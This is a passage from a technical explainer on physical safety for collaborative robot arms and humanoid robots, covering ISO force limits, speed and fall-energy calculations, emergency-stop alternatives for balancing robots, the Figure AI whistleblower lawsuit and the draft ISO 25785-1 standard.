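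Using a more exact effective mass made the prediction worse. For the Franka arm, the researchers calculated 2.9 kilograms for the actual posture, about half the value from ISO's rule. This raised the permitted speed to 0.55 metres per second and the measured force to as much as 413 newtons. Zanella and colleagues had found that ISO's mass rule was mostly too strict for the same arm. The extra mass in the rule may partly make up for effects the spring model leaves out, such as motors that keep pushing until the robot reacts.

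Kirschner and colleagues also conclude that the formula overestimates forces on the back, but this is less convincing. With ISO's limit of 420 newtons, the formula would allow the Franka arm to move at about 1.0 metre per second, but they tested it at no more than 0.63, where low readings would be expected.

They recommend measuring brief contacts with a trapped body part instead of calculating them. They also recommend using separate words for how long a contact lasts and whether the body part can move. COVR deals with the ambiguity by splitting each recording at half a second, as in the gripper example. A 2020 draft of the new robot standard moved the older definitions into footnotes, which Kirschner and colleagues considered an improvement but not a solution.

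### Changes and contacts that nobody listed

The same measurements show why a small change to the program can matter. A KUKA arm moving at 0.36 metres per second hit the instrument with 279 newtons, just within the transient limit for a hand. At the same speed but ten centimetres closer to its base, it hit with 368 newtons. An installer who moves a tray by that distance can push the force over the limit without changing the speed or the gripper.

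COVR requires a new validation after any change to the program, and recommends locking the controller so that only authorised people can make changes. A heavier workpiece or a different tool also needs its own test. DGUV calls for another check after a crash, a repair, or wear in the joints or brakes, though an internal system test or a reference measurement may be enough after wear or a repair. It also calls for a yearly inspection.

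Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find an acceptable speed for one contact point and one body part, and that did not include measuring pressure. Testing three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, during which the robot cannot work. They conclude that such testing makes flexible workspaces uneconomical. A factory that changes its products every week therefore has a motive to skip the test.

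Even a careful test covers only the contacts on the list. If nobody noticed that a forearm fits between the robot's elbow and a pillar, nobody will measure the force there. That force may be higher than at the gripper, because a joint pushes harder close to its axis. DGUV's guide requires a way for a trapped person to free herself, such as a switch that releases the brakes. This also helps at contacts the test missed, as long as she can reach the switch.

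The American method also leaves out forces caused by the person's own movement. If an arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and a worker swings her hand towards it at 1 metre per second, the spring model predicts five times the force of the arm alone. Leaving this out is partly fair, since she would also hurt her hand on a stationary shelf. But according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Collaborative robot machine safety developments*, a review of the draft specification by Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that human speed and behaviour were not strongly represented, and that the criteria for acceptable limits did not include how often injuries happen.

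Accident records could help answer that last question, but only if they separated force-limited applications from fenced robots and compared the injuries with the hours people spend next to each kind. Workers may not report a bruise, and a register of serious injuries would miss most of the contacts that these limits are meant to soften. It would also include a cut from a sharp workpiece, even if the arm never exceeded its force limit.

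### Robots without a fixed task

Testers need to know the robot's job in advance. COVR calls for the final program and a separate test of every combination of tool, workpiece and contact. A robot that plans its own movements has no final program to test. Even with a fixed program, three tools, ten workpieces, eight contact points and two body parts would make 480 combinations, which would take more than ten working weeks at 52 minutes each.

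An installer can test the worst case instead, with the highest speed and heaviest load that the safety functions allow, in the posture that produces the most force. Similarly, COVR tests robots at maximum speed if they have no safety function to limit the energy of contact. A pass then covers every movement within those limits, provided that the installer has found the worst posture. However, the robot must then do every task at a speed suited to its most dangerous one.

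Limits on speed, force and load also don't account for the shape of the object in the gripper. A robot that clears tables will eventually pick up a knife. Its designer can restrict it to a list of approved objects, or rely on it to recognise sharp ones and handle them differently. Recognition would then be a safety function, and the designer would have to show how often it fails.

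## Humanoids that need strength

The arm beside the packing table does only one job, so its designer can choose motors that are just strong enough for it. Makers of humanoid robots want one machine to do many of the jobs that people do. Some of those jobs involve lifting heavy crates, and an arm strong enough to do that can also crush a hand.

### The force needed to hold 20 kilograms

To hold a 20-kilogram crate, a robot has to push up with 20 × 9.81 = 196 newtons. That is more than ISO allows in a clamped contact with any part of the body except the back and shoulders (210 newtons) and the thighs and knees (220 newtons). A robot whose motors could never exceed the 140-newton limit for a hand could hold about 14 kilograms, and one restricted to the 65-newton limit for a face could hold less than 7.

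The arm's own weight makes the conflict worse. Suppose the robot holds the crate in one hand, with a 4-kilogram arm stretched out 60 centimetres from the shoulder. The arm's weight adds the equivalent of about 20 newtons at the hand, so the shoulder motor must supply the equivalent of 216 newtons there. If the robot then puts the crate down and presses on something below its hand, the arm's weight adds to the motor's force, and the total can reach about 235 newtons, which is above ISO's clamping limit for every part of the body.

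With the hand 30 centimetres from the shoulder, the same motor could push with about 430 newtons if the elbow is strong enough to transmit that force. A motor chosen to handle a heavy load at full reach therefore gives the robot much more force than the task needs when the hand is close to the body, where the robot could trap someone against its chest.

When the robot lifts with both hands, each arm carries half the crate, and its maximum downward force falls to about 137 newtons. That is just within the ISO limit for a person's hand but above the 110 newtons allowed on the abdomen, and both arms can press on the same person.

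The crate's weight is also a hazard. If the robot lowers the crate onto a hand resting on a table, the crate presses with its full 196 newtons even after the power goes off, and only a lighter load would reduce that force.

### What a heavier robot does to the speed limit

Humanoids also tend to be heavier than the arms that installers use near people. ISO's rule for effective mass counts half of the moving parts, which gives 40 kilograms for a walking robot that weighs 80. With the same face as in the earlier example, the reduced mass is

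μ = (40 × 4.4) / (40 + 4.4) = 3.96 kg,

and the speed limits for free and clamped contact are

v = 65 / √(75,000 × 3.96) = 0.12 m/s,

v = 65 / √(75,000 × 40) = 0.04 m/s.

The light Franka arm could move at 0.15 metres per second if the head was free to move and 0.10 if it was trapped. The humanoid's effective mass is seven times as large, but its speed limit for a free head is only a fifth lower. This is because the head's own mass caps the reduced mass in a free impact, though not when the head is trapped. Even an infinitely heavy robot could touch a free face at 0.11 metres per second.

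The pattern is the same for hands. The table uses ISO's limits of 280 newtons for a free hand and 140 for a trapped one, and the last column adds a 20-kilogram load to the robot's effective mass.

| Contact | Franka arm, 5.5 kg (m/s) | Humanoid, 40 kg (m/s) | Humanoid with load, 60 kg (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, free | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Face, trapped | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hand, free | 1.39 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
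| Hand, trapped | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

At 0.04 metres per second, a robot would need about 13 seconds to reach for a cup half a metre away, and nobody would buy it. If it walked at 0.5 metres per second, which is slow for a person, the spring model gives a peak force of about 270 newtons on a face that is free to move and about 870 newtons on a trapped one, which is more than the roughly 660 newtons that break an upper jaw.

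The 40-kilogram figure is a cautious estimate for a humanoid's hand. ISO wrote the rule for arms fixed to a base, and a hand on a loosely bent arm may hit someone with only a few kilograms of mass behind it. But a robot that walks into someone with its torso, or with a straight, stiff arm in front of it, can hit them with much of its mass. A designer who wants to use a lower figure would have to show that the robot never moves that way near people.

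Factory installers can avoid the face limit more easily by keeping the robot below head height. This works for an arm on a bench, but not for a walking robot whose hands can reach the head of a child or a seated person. According to Mint, one humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China.

### A fall that no motor limit can prevent

Suppose the 80-kilogram robot stands with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. Gravity can then release

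E = m g h = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 700 J

if the robot falls. ISO's transient limit for the chest corresponds to only about 1.6 joules, the energy that Benzi and colleagues allowed their simulated arm. The robot's centre of mass has to sink by just two millimetres to release that much.

Only part of the 700 joules would reach a person. Much of the energy goes into the floor and the robot's own joints, and a standing person gets hit before the fall is complete. We can estimate how much might be left by treating the robot as a stiff pole, 1.8 metres tall, that tips over without bending. When it has tipped by 45 degrees, the fall has released 207 joules, and the robot's head is at about the chest height of an adult standing 1.3 metres away. If her chest is free to move back, about 120 joules go into the tissue according to the spring model, almost 80 times what ISO's limit implies.

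A real robot would probably bend at the knees or hips, and she might step aside or catch it with her hands. The spring model is also unreliable this far above its normal range. Even so, the energy would have to be much lower for the fall to be harmless, and the robot would hit her faster if she were lying on the floor.

Weaker motors don't help with any of this, since gravity supplies the energy. They could make a fall more likely, because a robot that stumbles needs quick, strong leg movements to catch itself. The 80-kilogram figure is realistic. The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot of that weight, and Mint reports that some humanoids are approaching 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the paper that a humanoid that loses power could fall over and crush someone.

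The makers say they know of no one who has been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. This is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids work close to people yet. For example, robots from the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

The most detailed public claims about how hard a humanoid can hit come from a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian company that develops humanoids for factories and homes. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025. He says that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. His claims about the robots are allegations, and Figure denies them.

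Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint. Gruendel says that he tested the impacts of the Figure 02 model in July 2025, and that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

The complaint also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed the employee standing next to it. The passage of the complaint that Gizmodo quotes says the gash in the stainless-steel door was a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) deep, as does Landymore's Futurism article, *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*. Robotics & Automation News (2025) credits Futurism but gives three-quarters of an inch, which is probably a copying error.

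The force figures are hard to judge because the press reports give only multiples, not newtons. Robot-safety researchers often assume that an adult's forehead breaks at roughly 4,000 newtons. Twice that is 8,000 newtons, and if this is also twenty times the pain threshold, the threshold is 400 newtons, about three times ISO's limit for the forehead. If Gruendel had started from ISO's 130 newtons, twenty times the pain threshold would be only 2,600 newtons, less than the assumed fracture force. He may have used the pain threshold of another body part, or a lower fracture force for a thinner part of the skull.

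Even the lower figure, 2,600 newtons, would be alarming, since it is about four times the force that breaks an upper jaw. But the measured force also depends on what the robot hit. In the spring model, a surface four times as stiff doubles the force at the same speed, so the force of a punch against a hard plate is a poor estimate of the force on a head unless the tester corrects for the difference in stiffness.

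A humanoid can be strong without hitting as hard as the Figure 02 allegedly did. The Figure 02 can carry up to 25 kilograms, which takes about 245 newtons. A blow of 8,000 newtons is more than thirty times that, and it comes mainly from speed. Carrying a crate doesn't require superhuman speed, so a lower speed limit could have made the blows much weaker without reducing the load the robot could carry. It would not have changed how hard the robot can press on a trapped hand.

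*'Skull-Cracking Force'* (Kalil, 2025), a blog post about the complaint, lists further allegations that employees stood close to the robots without barriers, training or reliable emergency stops, and that one robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. Gruendel says he tried to get a certified emergency stop, and that the company cooperated at first but then dropped the plan. He also says its chief engineer removed a physical safety feature because he disliked how it looked. If true, this illustrates why ISO prefers measures that are hard to remove.

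Figure's spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says the company raised his salary by $10,000 a year the day after the impact test, and attributed his dismissal on 2 September 2025 to a change in direction. Kalil notes that Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach" in a LinkedIn post in June 2025. Figure could cite that post, but it was about the battery and doesn't contradict what he says about impacts a month later.

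Reports on the company up to early October 2026 mention no judgment or settlement. A judgment might not resolve the engineering question. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, says one of the Californian laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. He could therefore win even if his force figures were wrong. He could also lose with correct figures, for example if Figure proved that it had other reasons to dismiss him.

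An independent repeat of his tests would be more useful, but it became harder to arrange in September 2026, when Figure had most of its Figure 02 robots melted down in a Finnish steel mill to protect the details of its hardware. Newer models are in production, and in May Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the company would soon lease robots to households for about $600 a month. Finding out how hard those robots hit would require separate tests.

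### Makers that bet on low energy

NEO, a humanoid for the home from the company 1X, has motors that pull on tendons and a soft covering that pads its body. 1X says the robot weighs about 30 kilograms, well under half as much as Neura's model, and presents the light, soft build as a reason to trust it around people.

A lighter robot does less harm in an impact. Under ISO's rule, NEO's effective mass is 15 kilograms, so it could touch a trapped face at 0.06 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for the heavier robot, and its padding should raise that further. If NEO's centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor, a fall would release about 235 joules, a third of what the heavier robot would release. That is still about 150 times the 1.6-joule limit for a chest.

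A light robot can still be strong. 1X says that NEO can lift about 70 kilograms and carry 25. Lifting 70 kilograms takes almost 690 newtons, nearly five times ISO's clamping limit for a hand. How much of that force NEO could apply to a trapped person depends on its posture and on which joints it uses, since lifting with the legs uses different motors than squeezing between the hands. This can't be worked out from the published weight and lifting capacity, which are also the company's own figures. A buyer would need measurements of force and pressure at the hands, elbows and knees, including when the control software fails.

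Brad Porter, the founder of Cobot, thinks many jobs don't need this much strength. His company is developing wheeled robots with arms to push carts in hospitals or sort parts in factories. They move at walking speed and have a weak grip. "We don't need to impart a lot of energy into this space," he told Mint.

Porter sells the kind of robot he argues for, but his argument is sound for the hazards he has in mind. A gripper too weak to crush a hand stays that way whatever the software does, and a robot on a low, wide base is unlikely to topple onto someone. Dexmate, another American company, puts the battery and electronics in the wheeled base of its robots to make them less likely to topple. A wheeled robot can usually also cut its power and stay where it is, so its maker can combine weak arms with an ordinary emergency stop.

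The carts are a bigger problem. A robot that pushes with 40 newtons more than it needs to overcome friction can bring a 200-kilogram cart to 1 metre per second within two and a half metres. The cart then carries 100 joules, more than 60 times the figure for a chest, even though the robot never pushed harder than an ISO limit would allow. Anyone who steps out of a doorway into its path depends on the robot's sensors and brakes. Porter's robots could avoid this only by pushing lighter carts or moving more slowly.

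Low strength also restricts what a company can sell. A robot limited to 14 kilograms can sort parts or fold laundry, but it cannot carry a full crate of bottles or help a fallen person stand up. Noble Machines, which builds a two-legged humanoid for construction sites, factories and mines, would have little use for such a robot. It argues instead that a robot makes work safer by taking a person's place near toxic chemicals or heavy machinery. That is a good argument where the robot works alone, but replacing one worker doesn't protect the colleagues who still work next to the robot.

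### Strength only when the task needs it

One compromise is to give the robot strong motors but allow their full strength only for heavy work. The robot might run with a limit of 60 newtons while it tidies a kitchen, raise the limit to 250 newtons when it lifts a crate, and lower it again afterwards. Benzi and colleagues tested a similar idea in simulation, using an energy tank whose limit depends on which part of the person's body is nearest.

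The arrangement reduces risk. If the robot needs its full strength for five minutes a day, a fault during the rest of the day is less dangerous, as long as the fault doesn't also affect the limit. However, the robot is always physically capable of 250 newtons, and the lower limit depends on software to apply it at the right times, so the arrangement gives less protection than weak motors would.

A robot may raise its force limit at the wrong time. Suppose it pulls at a drawer and meets a resistance of 150 newtons. The drawer may be jammed, in which case more force is the right response, or a child's arm may be caught behind it. A force sensor in the wrist can give the same reading in both cases, so a controller that raises the limit whenever it meets resistance would also raise it when someone is trapped. The controller needs other information, such as a camera image, but the image may not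 show what is behind the drawer.

Lowering the limit again takes time. A robot holding a 20-kilogram crate needs 196 newtons to support it and cannot switch to a 60-newton limit without dropping it. If the robot takes two seconds to put the crate down, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres. The robot would have to detect them from more than 3.2 metres away, which is longer than many kitchens. The calculation is the same as for a protective stop, except that the time to put down the load replaces the braking time.

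A detector that checks for people before a robot raises its limit can be right 99.99 percent of the time and still be far less reliable than engineers expect of a safety function. Suppose the robot raises its limit 200 times in a ten-hour day, and the detector wrongly concludes that nobody is in the way once in 10,000 times. That is one mistake every 50 days, or 500 hours of operation. Performance level d, the usual requirement for a robot's safety functions, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is 2,000 times less often. The comparison is rough because the standard's figure covers random hardware faults, and most of the detector's mistakes would injure nobody.

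According to Kalil, Gruendel also alleges in the lawsuit against Figure that the robots lacked reliable presence sensing while the company was preparing to put them into homes. If he is right, a limit that depends on whether a person is nearby would have been unreliable.

Designers can make the decision easier by choosing a simpler condition. A switch on a storeroom door can connect the full motor current only while the door is closed and the room is empty. A worker can hold down an enabling device during a heavy lift, but she must keep her own hands and everyone else out of the way. Agility's Plexiglas cage is an extreme version, in which the robot can use all its strength because people are outside. None of these conditions requires the robot to understand what it is looking at, but they reduce the flexibility that is the reason for buying a humanoid.

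Gearing offers a partial solution that needs no decision. Lifting 20 kilograms at 0.1 metres per second takes only about 20 watts, so a small motor with a high gear ratio can do it. Such a joint is strong but always slow, even if the software fails. It can still crush a trapped hand, but its force builds up more slowly, which gives the person and the robot's sensors more time to react. The designer also has to account for the motor's rotor, which adds to the effective mass through the gears, as described earlier. The robot would be slow at light work too, unless it had a second gear, and then something would again have to decide when to shift.

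### Letting a separate controller decide

Supporters of conditional limits can reply that a separate safety controller can determine when extra strength is safe, so the program that plans the robot's movements doesn't have to. The controller has its own processor and a much simpler job, and it can block extra strength whatever the planning program requests. Factories already accept limits of this kind. Under speed and separation monitoring, a safety-rated scanner slows an arm when somebody comes close, even though the arm could physically move faster.

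Some companies are building such systems for humanoids. Nvidia, the chip designer, has announced one that interprets sensor data about possible hazards and stops the robot when conditions aren't safe. Fort Robotics in Philadelphia makes controllers that combine information from several sources, including cameras and sensors mounted around the workplace. Its chief executive, Samuel Reeves, told Mint that the robot should have trustworthy information about a person's location and pose.

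A separate controller is a good way to guard against bad commands from a learned policy. It can also use sensors that the robot doesn't carry, such as a ceiling camera, which may well detect the child behind the drawer. But while a factory scanner only has to detect that something is within a certain distance, this controller has to interpret the scene to distinguish whether 150 newtons of resistance come from a jammed drawer or an arm. If it does this with a neural network, its errors are as hard to predict as those of the network it supervises.

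Giving the safety controller more information can also make it less independent. Amit Goel, Nvidia's senior director of robotics and edge-AI ecosystem, describes a "safety brain" and a "functional brain" that need to exchange information often and with a lot of context. This should improve the safety controller's decisions. But if it relies on the planning program's description of the scene, it may miss a person whom that program has overlooked. Two controllers that share a camera or a training set can fail together, just as two channels with the same programming error can.

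Research on humanoids has concentrated on this kind of sensing. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that work on physical safety emphasises using several kinds of sensors to avoid collisions, joints and surfaces that give way, and controllers that can cope with hardware failures and falls. Fewer studies dealt with standards or software security. The gap in security research matters particularly for conditional limits, because anyone who can change the condition can unlock the robot's full strength.

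A designer who uses a safety controller should therefore still choose the weakest motors that can do the robot's heaviest task. If the controller fails to detect a trapped hand, a robot built to lift 20 kilograms can't press on it nearly as hard as one built to lift 70. The designer also has to decide what the controller should do when it detects a hazard. Nvidia's system stops the robot, which is safe for a wheeled robot carrying nothing, but a two-legged robot holding a crate still needs power to stay upright.

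## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

A fixed arm is usually safest with its power off. Its brakes lock, bolts hold its base to the floor, and a faulty program can no longer move it. A standing humanoid needs power to stay upright, because its weight sits high above two small feet and its motors have to correct its tilt many times a second. If an emergency stop cuts that power, the arms stop swinging but the whole robot falls, with the hundreds of joules of energy calculated in the previous section.

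People nearby have little time to move away. If the robot tips over like the stiff pole in the earlier example, it takes about 1.2 seconds to go from leaning 3 degrees to leaning 45 degrees, where its head can hit someone 1.3 metres away. The same fall takes about 0.7 seconds if the robot was walking at 0.5 metres per second when its feet stopped. A real robot with limp joints would crumple rather than tip, which makes its path harder to predict.

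Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of Fort Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that cutting power immediately (a category 0 stop) can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it. He sells an alternative, but his argument is physically sound when someone is close enough to be hit by the falling robot. If the robot is alone in an aisle and repeatedly hitting a shelf, cutting the power may damage only the robot.

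### What can replace a power cut

A designer has four main alternatives, and each one needs some part of the robot to keep working.

| Response | What has to keep working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still and balance | Battery, leg motors, joint and tilt sensors, balance software | Upright with the power on, and still able to fall |
| Kneel or sit | The same parts until the robot is down, plus free floor space | Low and stable, so the power can go off |
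| Fold downwards | Motor drives that can slow the joints | On the floor, after a softer landing |
| Fall away from people | Some control of the legs, a prediction of the fall, and the position of everyone nearby | On the floor, in a chosen direction |

Standing still is the quickest response, since the robot doesn't have to change its posture much, but it takes a lot of computing. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, require the robot to update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second and to calculate whole-body movements within 20 milliseconds, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion, told the newspaper that a humanoid with slower updates can barely move. A controller can meet these performance requirements and still crash.

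A robot that kneels or sits ends up in a posture it can hold without power. But this takes longer, and the robot must keep its balance all the way down, perhaps while holding a crate. If the balance software fails halfway, the robot still falls, though from a lower height.

Folding requires simpler software. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety*, a case study by a company that makes safety controllers, describes motor drives that resist joint movement to guide an unavoidable fall. If an 80-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops freely by half a metre, it reaches 3.1 metres per second and has about 390 joules of kinetic energy. If the drives hold the descent to 0.5 metres per second, it takes a second and the robot has only 10 joules at the bottom. Many electric motors also resist rotation when a circuit connects their windings together, even with a dead battery. A designer could use this as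 a last resort, but it only slows the fall and doesn't control its direction.

Making the robot fall away from people requires the most information. Within about a second, the robot has to detect where everyone is, predict where it will land, and still have enough control to change where it lands. Synapticon's *HUMANOIDsafety TECHNICAL TALK* advertises safety zones that take a predicted fall into account. Such zones could help keep people out of the way, but a robot in a narrow aisle with workers on both sides may have no safe direction to fall.

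### The controller inside the stop

An ordinary emergency stop is valuable because it bypasses whatever has gone wrong. Most of the alternatives for a balancing robot depend on the same motors, sensors and software that may be at fault.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation of the company's two-legged robot, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. The company then added an external safety controller, but this created a new way for Digit to fall, because the robot fell over if communication with it failed.

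Agility moved the safety controller onto the robot, as a small industrial computer separate from the main control system, and added a category 1 stop, which works even when communication fails. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* adds that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the onboard computer's safety functions meet performance level d, the usual level for industrial robots, but the robot still depends on its balance software to carry out the stop.

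Whether a robot can still lower itself safely depends on the fault. If a learned policy sends the robot towards a person, separate balance software can still sit it down. But if a tilt sensor gives false readings, the software that should lower the robot uses those readings too. A second, independent tilt sensor would help, as would a way of folding that doesn't use tilt readings. Designers therefore need to keep the software that chooses tasks separate from the software that keeps the robot upright, and plan for the failure of each.

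### What the makers have built

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It can also move out of the person's way or stand still, depending on what its sensors detect. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*, the robot first slows down, then stops, sits or switches off its motors if the person keeps coming closer.

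All of this is meant to prevent contact. Agility Robotics says Digit 5 will work without barriers but "at a safe distance" from people. That is a form of speed and separation monitoring, not force limiting. Limiting force would be hard with this robot, which weighs 129 kilograms, according to Türkiye Gazetesi, and can lift almost 23 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 1,140 joules.

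The distance people must keep from Digit 5 depends on how quickly it can get down. Suppose it needs 1.5 seconds from detecting a person to kneeling stably. A person walking at normal speed covers 2.4 metres in that time, and a cautious installer would add the robot's height of 1.8 metres in case the descent fails. The robot would then have to detect the person 4.2 metres away, even if it was standing still. The fixed arm in the earlier example needed only 1.1 metres while moving at twice a humanoid's slow walking pace.

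The 1.5 seconds is a guess. Stopping and descent times are missing from Agility's account, Synapticon's case study, Nvidia's technical description of its safety system and Mint's report on Neura. Anyone planning a shared workspace would need those times for the heaviest load and the worst posture, such as halfway through a step.

Digit's record so far provides little evidence about kneeling near people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but earlier models had to work behind barriers. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told the publication that a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. That is a good commercial reason to remove the barriers, but without them safety depends on the sensors and the balance software.

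Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with Fort Robotics that gives a supervisor a handheld stop control and lets Digit use sensors elsewhere in the building. A supervisor can help when a robot behaves oddly for several seconds, but can't watch 500 robots closely enough to prevent a sudden blow.

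Neura's last defence is to have the robot fold up. Its founder, David Reger, told Mint that if a knee joint of the 4NE1 stops responding, for example, the robot first tries to regain its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This order is sensible, but the other joints must compensate for the failed knee if the robot is to fold neatly. According to Porsche, Neura also says the robot's artificial skin detects a touch shortly before contact. That could start a reaction slightly earlier, but a few centimetres is too little for a falling robot to get out of the way.

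Dexmate co-founder Yuzhe Qin told Mint that the company's robot, which has a wheeled base, "will not fall." Whether a wheeled robot falls depends on what it is holding and how hard it brakes. For example, a hypothetical 100-kilogram robot has its centre of mass 0.4 metres up and its front wheels 0.3 metres ahead of its centre. It holds a 20-kilogram box at a height of 1.8 metres, 0.9 metres in front of its centre. The robot is stable when standing still, but it tips forward if it brakes at more than about 2.3 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second squared, it stays upright and needs 0.56 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. A wheeled robot can therefore have a safe emergency stop if it brakes gently enough for the worst load.

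### Nvidia's separate safety computer

Nvidia builds a small safety processor, called the Functional Safety Island, into the robot's main computer module. The island has its own power, clock and connections, so a crash in the main processors shouldn't stop it. It can send a stop signal or change the robot's speed. Agility uses the computer module in Digit 5 to detect people.

The island can also relax protection. In one example, cameras in a loading area track workers around an automated forklift. While the area is empty, the island mutes the forklift's own safety sensors, which tend to register trailer walls as obstacles. When a worker enters, the island switches the sensors back on. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, failing lights or steam, and restores the onboard sensors if the images become unreliable.

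This protects well against failures that the monitor recognises. It is more dangerous if the cameras miss a worker in a clear image, because the forklift then drives with less protection than it would have had without the system. The island's decision logic is isolated from the main computer, but it still relies on neural networks outside the island to detect people. The island also doesn't balance a robot. Nvidia's Amit Goel told Quartz (2026) that coming to a stop at an obstacle "is not enough for a humanoid robot".

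Buyers should also check what any certificate covers. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* refers them to the current third-party documents for the particular configuration. If a robot's processor is certified but its legs and software are not, the certificate is weak evidence that the robot will sit down safely.

### The standard for balancing robots

No published ISO standard covers robots that fall when their power is cut in factories. According to BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, which proposes one, the industrial robot standard does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, the driverless truck standard excludes robots that balance, and the service robot standard does not address industrial workplaces.

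ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include robots with two or four legs and robots that balance on wheels, but not wheeled bases that stay upright when switched off. The standard excludes homes, public places and robots that a person steers the whole time. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular applications.

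The project won approval in May 2025, according to ZDNet Korea, and by early 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, which still had to go through wider comment, voting and final approval. ZDNet Korea gives May 2028 as the target for publication, and Mint reports mid-2028. Agility plans to ship Digit 5 in 2027, so the first customers will have to judge the robot before the standard is finished.

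ISO's public summary contains no rules for stopping and no contact limits. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. One manufacturer could then have its robot sit down, while another could have its robot fold. This approach makes sense while nobody knows which method works best, but customers could compare the results only if the standard also specifies how to measure them.

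Manufacturers play a large part in the drafting. Sethi reports that people from Agility and Boston Dynamics, another maker of legged robots, help lead the American delegation. These companies know better than most how such robots fail, but they also have products to sell before 2028.

The Chinese standards suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. That gives people more time to react, but it isn't a limit on contact force. In the earlier calculation, an 80-kilogram robot moving at that speed exerted about 870 newtons on a trapped face.

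### Choosing hazard by hazard

No single measure protects against every way a humanoid can hurt someone, so a designer has to consider each hazard separately. The procedure below follows ISO's order of measures and adds the checks that a balancing robot needs.

1. The designer describes the hazard, including the body part, whether it could be trapped, and whether the harmful energy comes from motors, motion or gravity.
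2. She looks for a redesign that removes the hazard, such as a lighter load, a wider gap or a wheeled base.
3. If the hazard remains, she calculates whether the robot can do the job within the contact limits. She repeats the calculation with the control software failing.
4. If it can't, she compares the time until harm with the time for a complete stop, and checks that the robot ends in a safe state.
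5. If a stop would come too late, she works out how far away people must be when the robot starts to react.
6. She checks whether the chosen measure makes another hazard worse, then tests the result on the real robot.

Take a two-legged robot that weighs 80 kilograms and stands 1.8 metres tall. It uses both arms to carry 10-kilogram boxes from a shelf to a table where people pack them. When its arms are loosely bent, each hand has an effective mass of 4 kilograms.

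The robot's arm could swing an empty hand into a worker's chest. The force would peak after about 19 milliseconds, too soon for a stop to prevent it, so the main protection has to be a speed limit. In the Magdeburg tests, pain began at about 110 newtons on the chest. Under the spring model, that force corresponds to a limit of 0.36 metres per second. Where a hand could reach someone's face, the limit falls to 0.16 metres per second. The designer should pad the arms and enforce both limits outside the software that plans the task.

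The robot could clamp a hand against the table by lowering a box onto it. The arms and the box together have an effective mass of about 18 kilograms, so the box may approach the table at no more than 0.12 metres per second. At that speed, the last ten centimetres take less than a second.

The lasting force matters too, because a power cut would leave the box and arms pressing on the worker's hand. A 10-kilogram box presses with 98 newtons and the arms add roughly 40. The total of about 138 newtons is just below ISO's limit of 140 for a hand, so 10 kilograms is about the heaviest box this robot should carry here. To remove that force, the robot should lift the box again when it detects the contact, and the worker needs a way to free herself if it doesn't.

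A 10 kg box that falls one metre onto a foot delivers 98 joules. Limiting the motors' force doesn't reduce that energy, and a stop could cause the drop if the robot holds the box by squeezing it. It is better to give the boxes handles and the robot hooks, which keep hold without power. Brakes in the arms must also lock when the power goes off. Locked brakes can keep a hand trapped, so they need a release that lowers the arms slowly. Carrying the box half a metre above the floor instead of one metre halves the energy of a drop, and safety shoes protect the toes against some of the remaining energy.

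Neither a motor limit nor a power cut protects people from a falling robot. Keeping everybody at least 1.8 metres away would work in an empty corridor, but not at a packing table. The floor between the shelf and the table is flat, so this job doesn't need legs, and the designer should choose a wheeled base that stays upright without power. If there were stairs on the route, she could keep the legs and have the robot put each box on one end of a conveyor, with the people at the other end.

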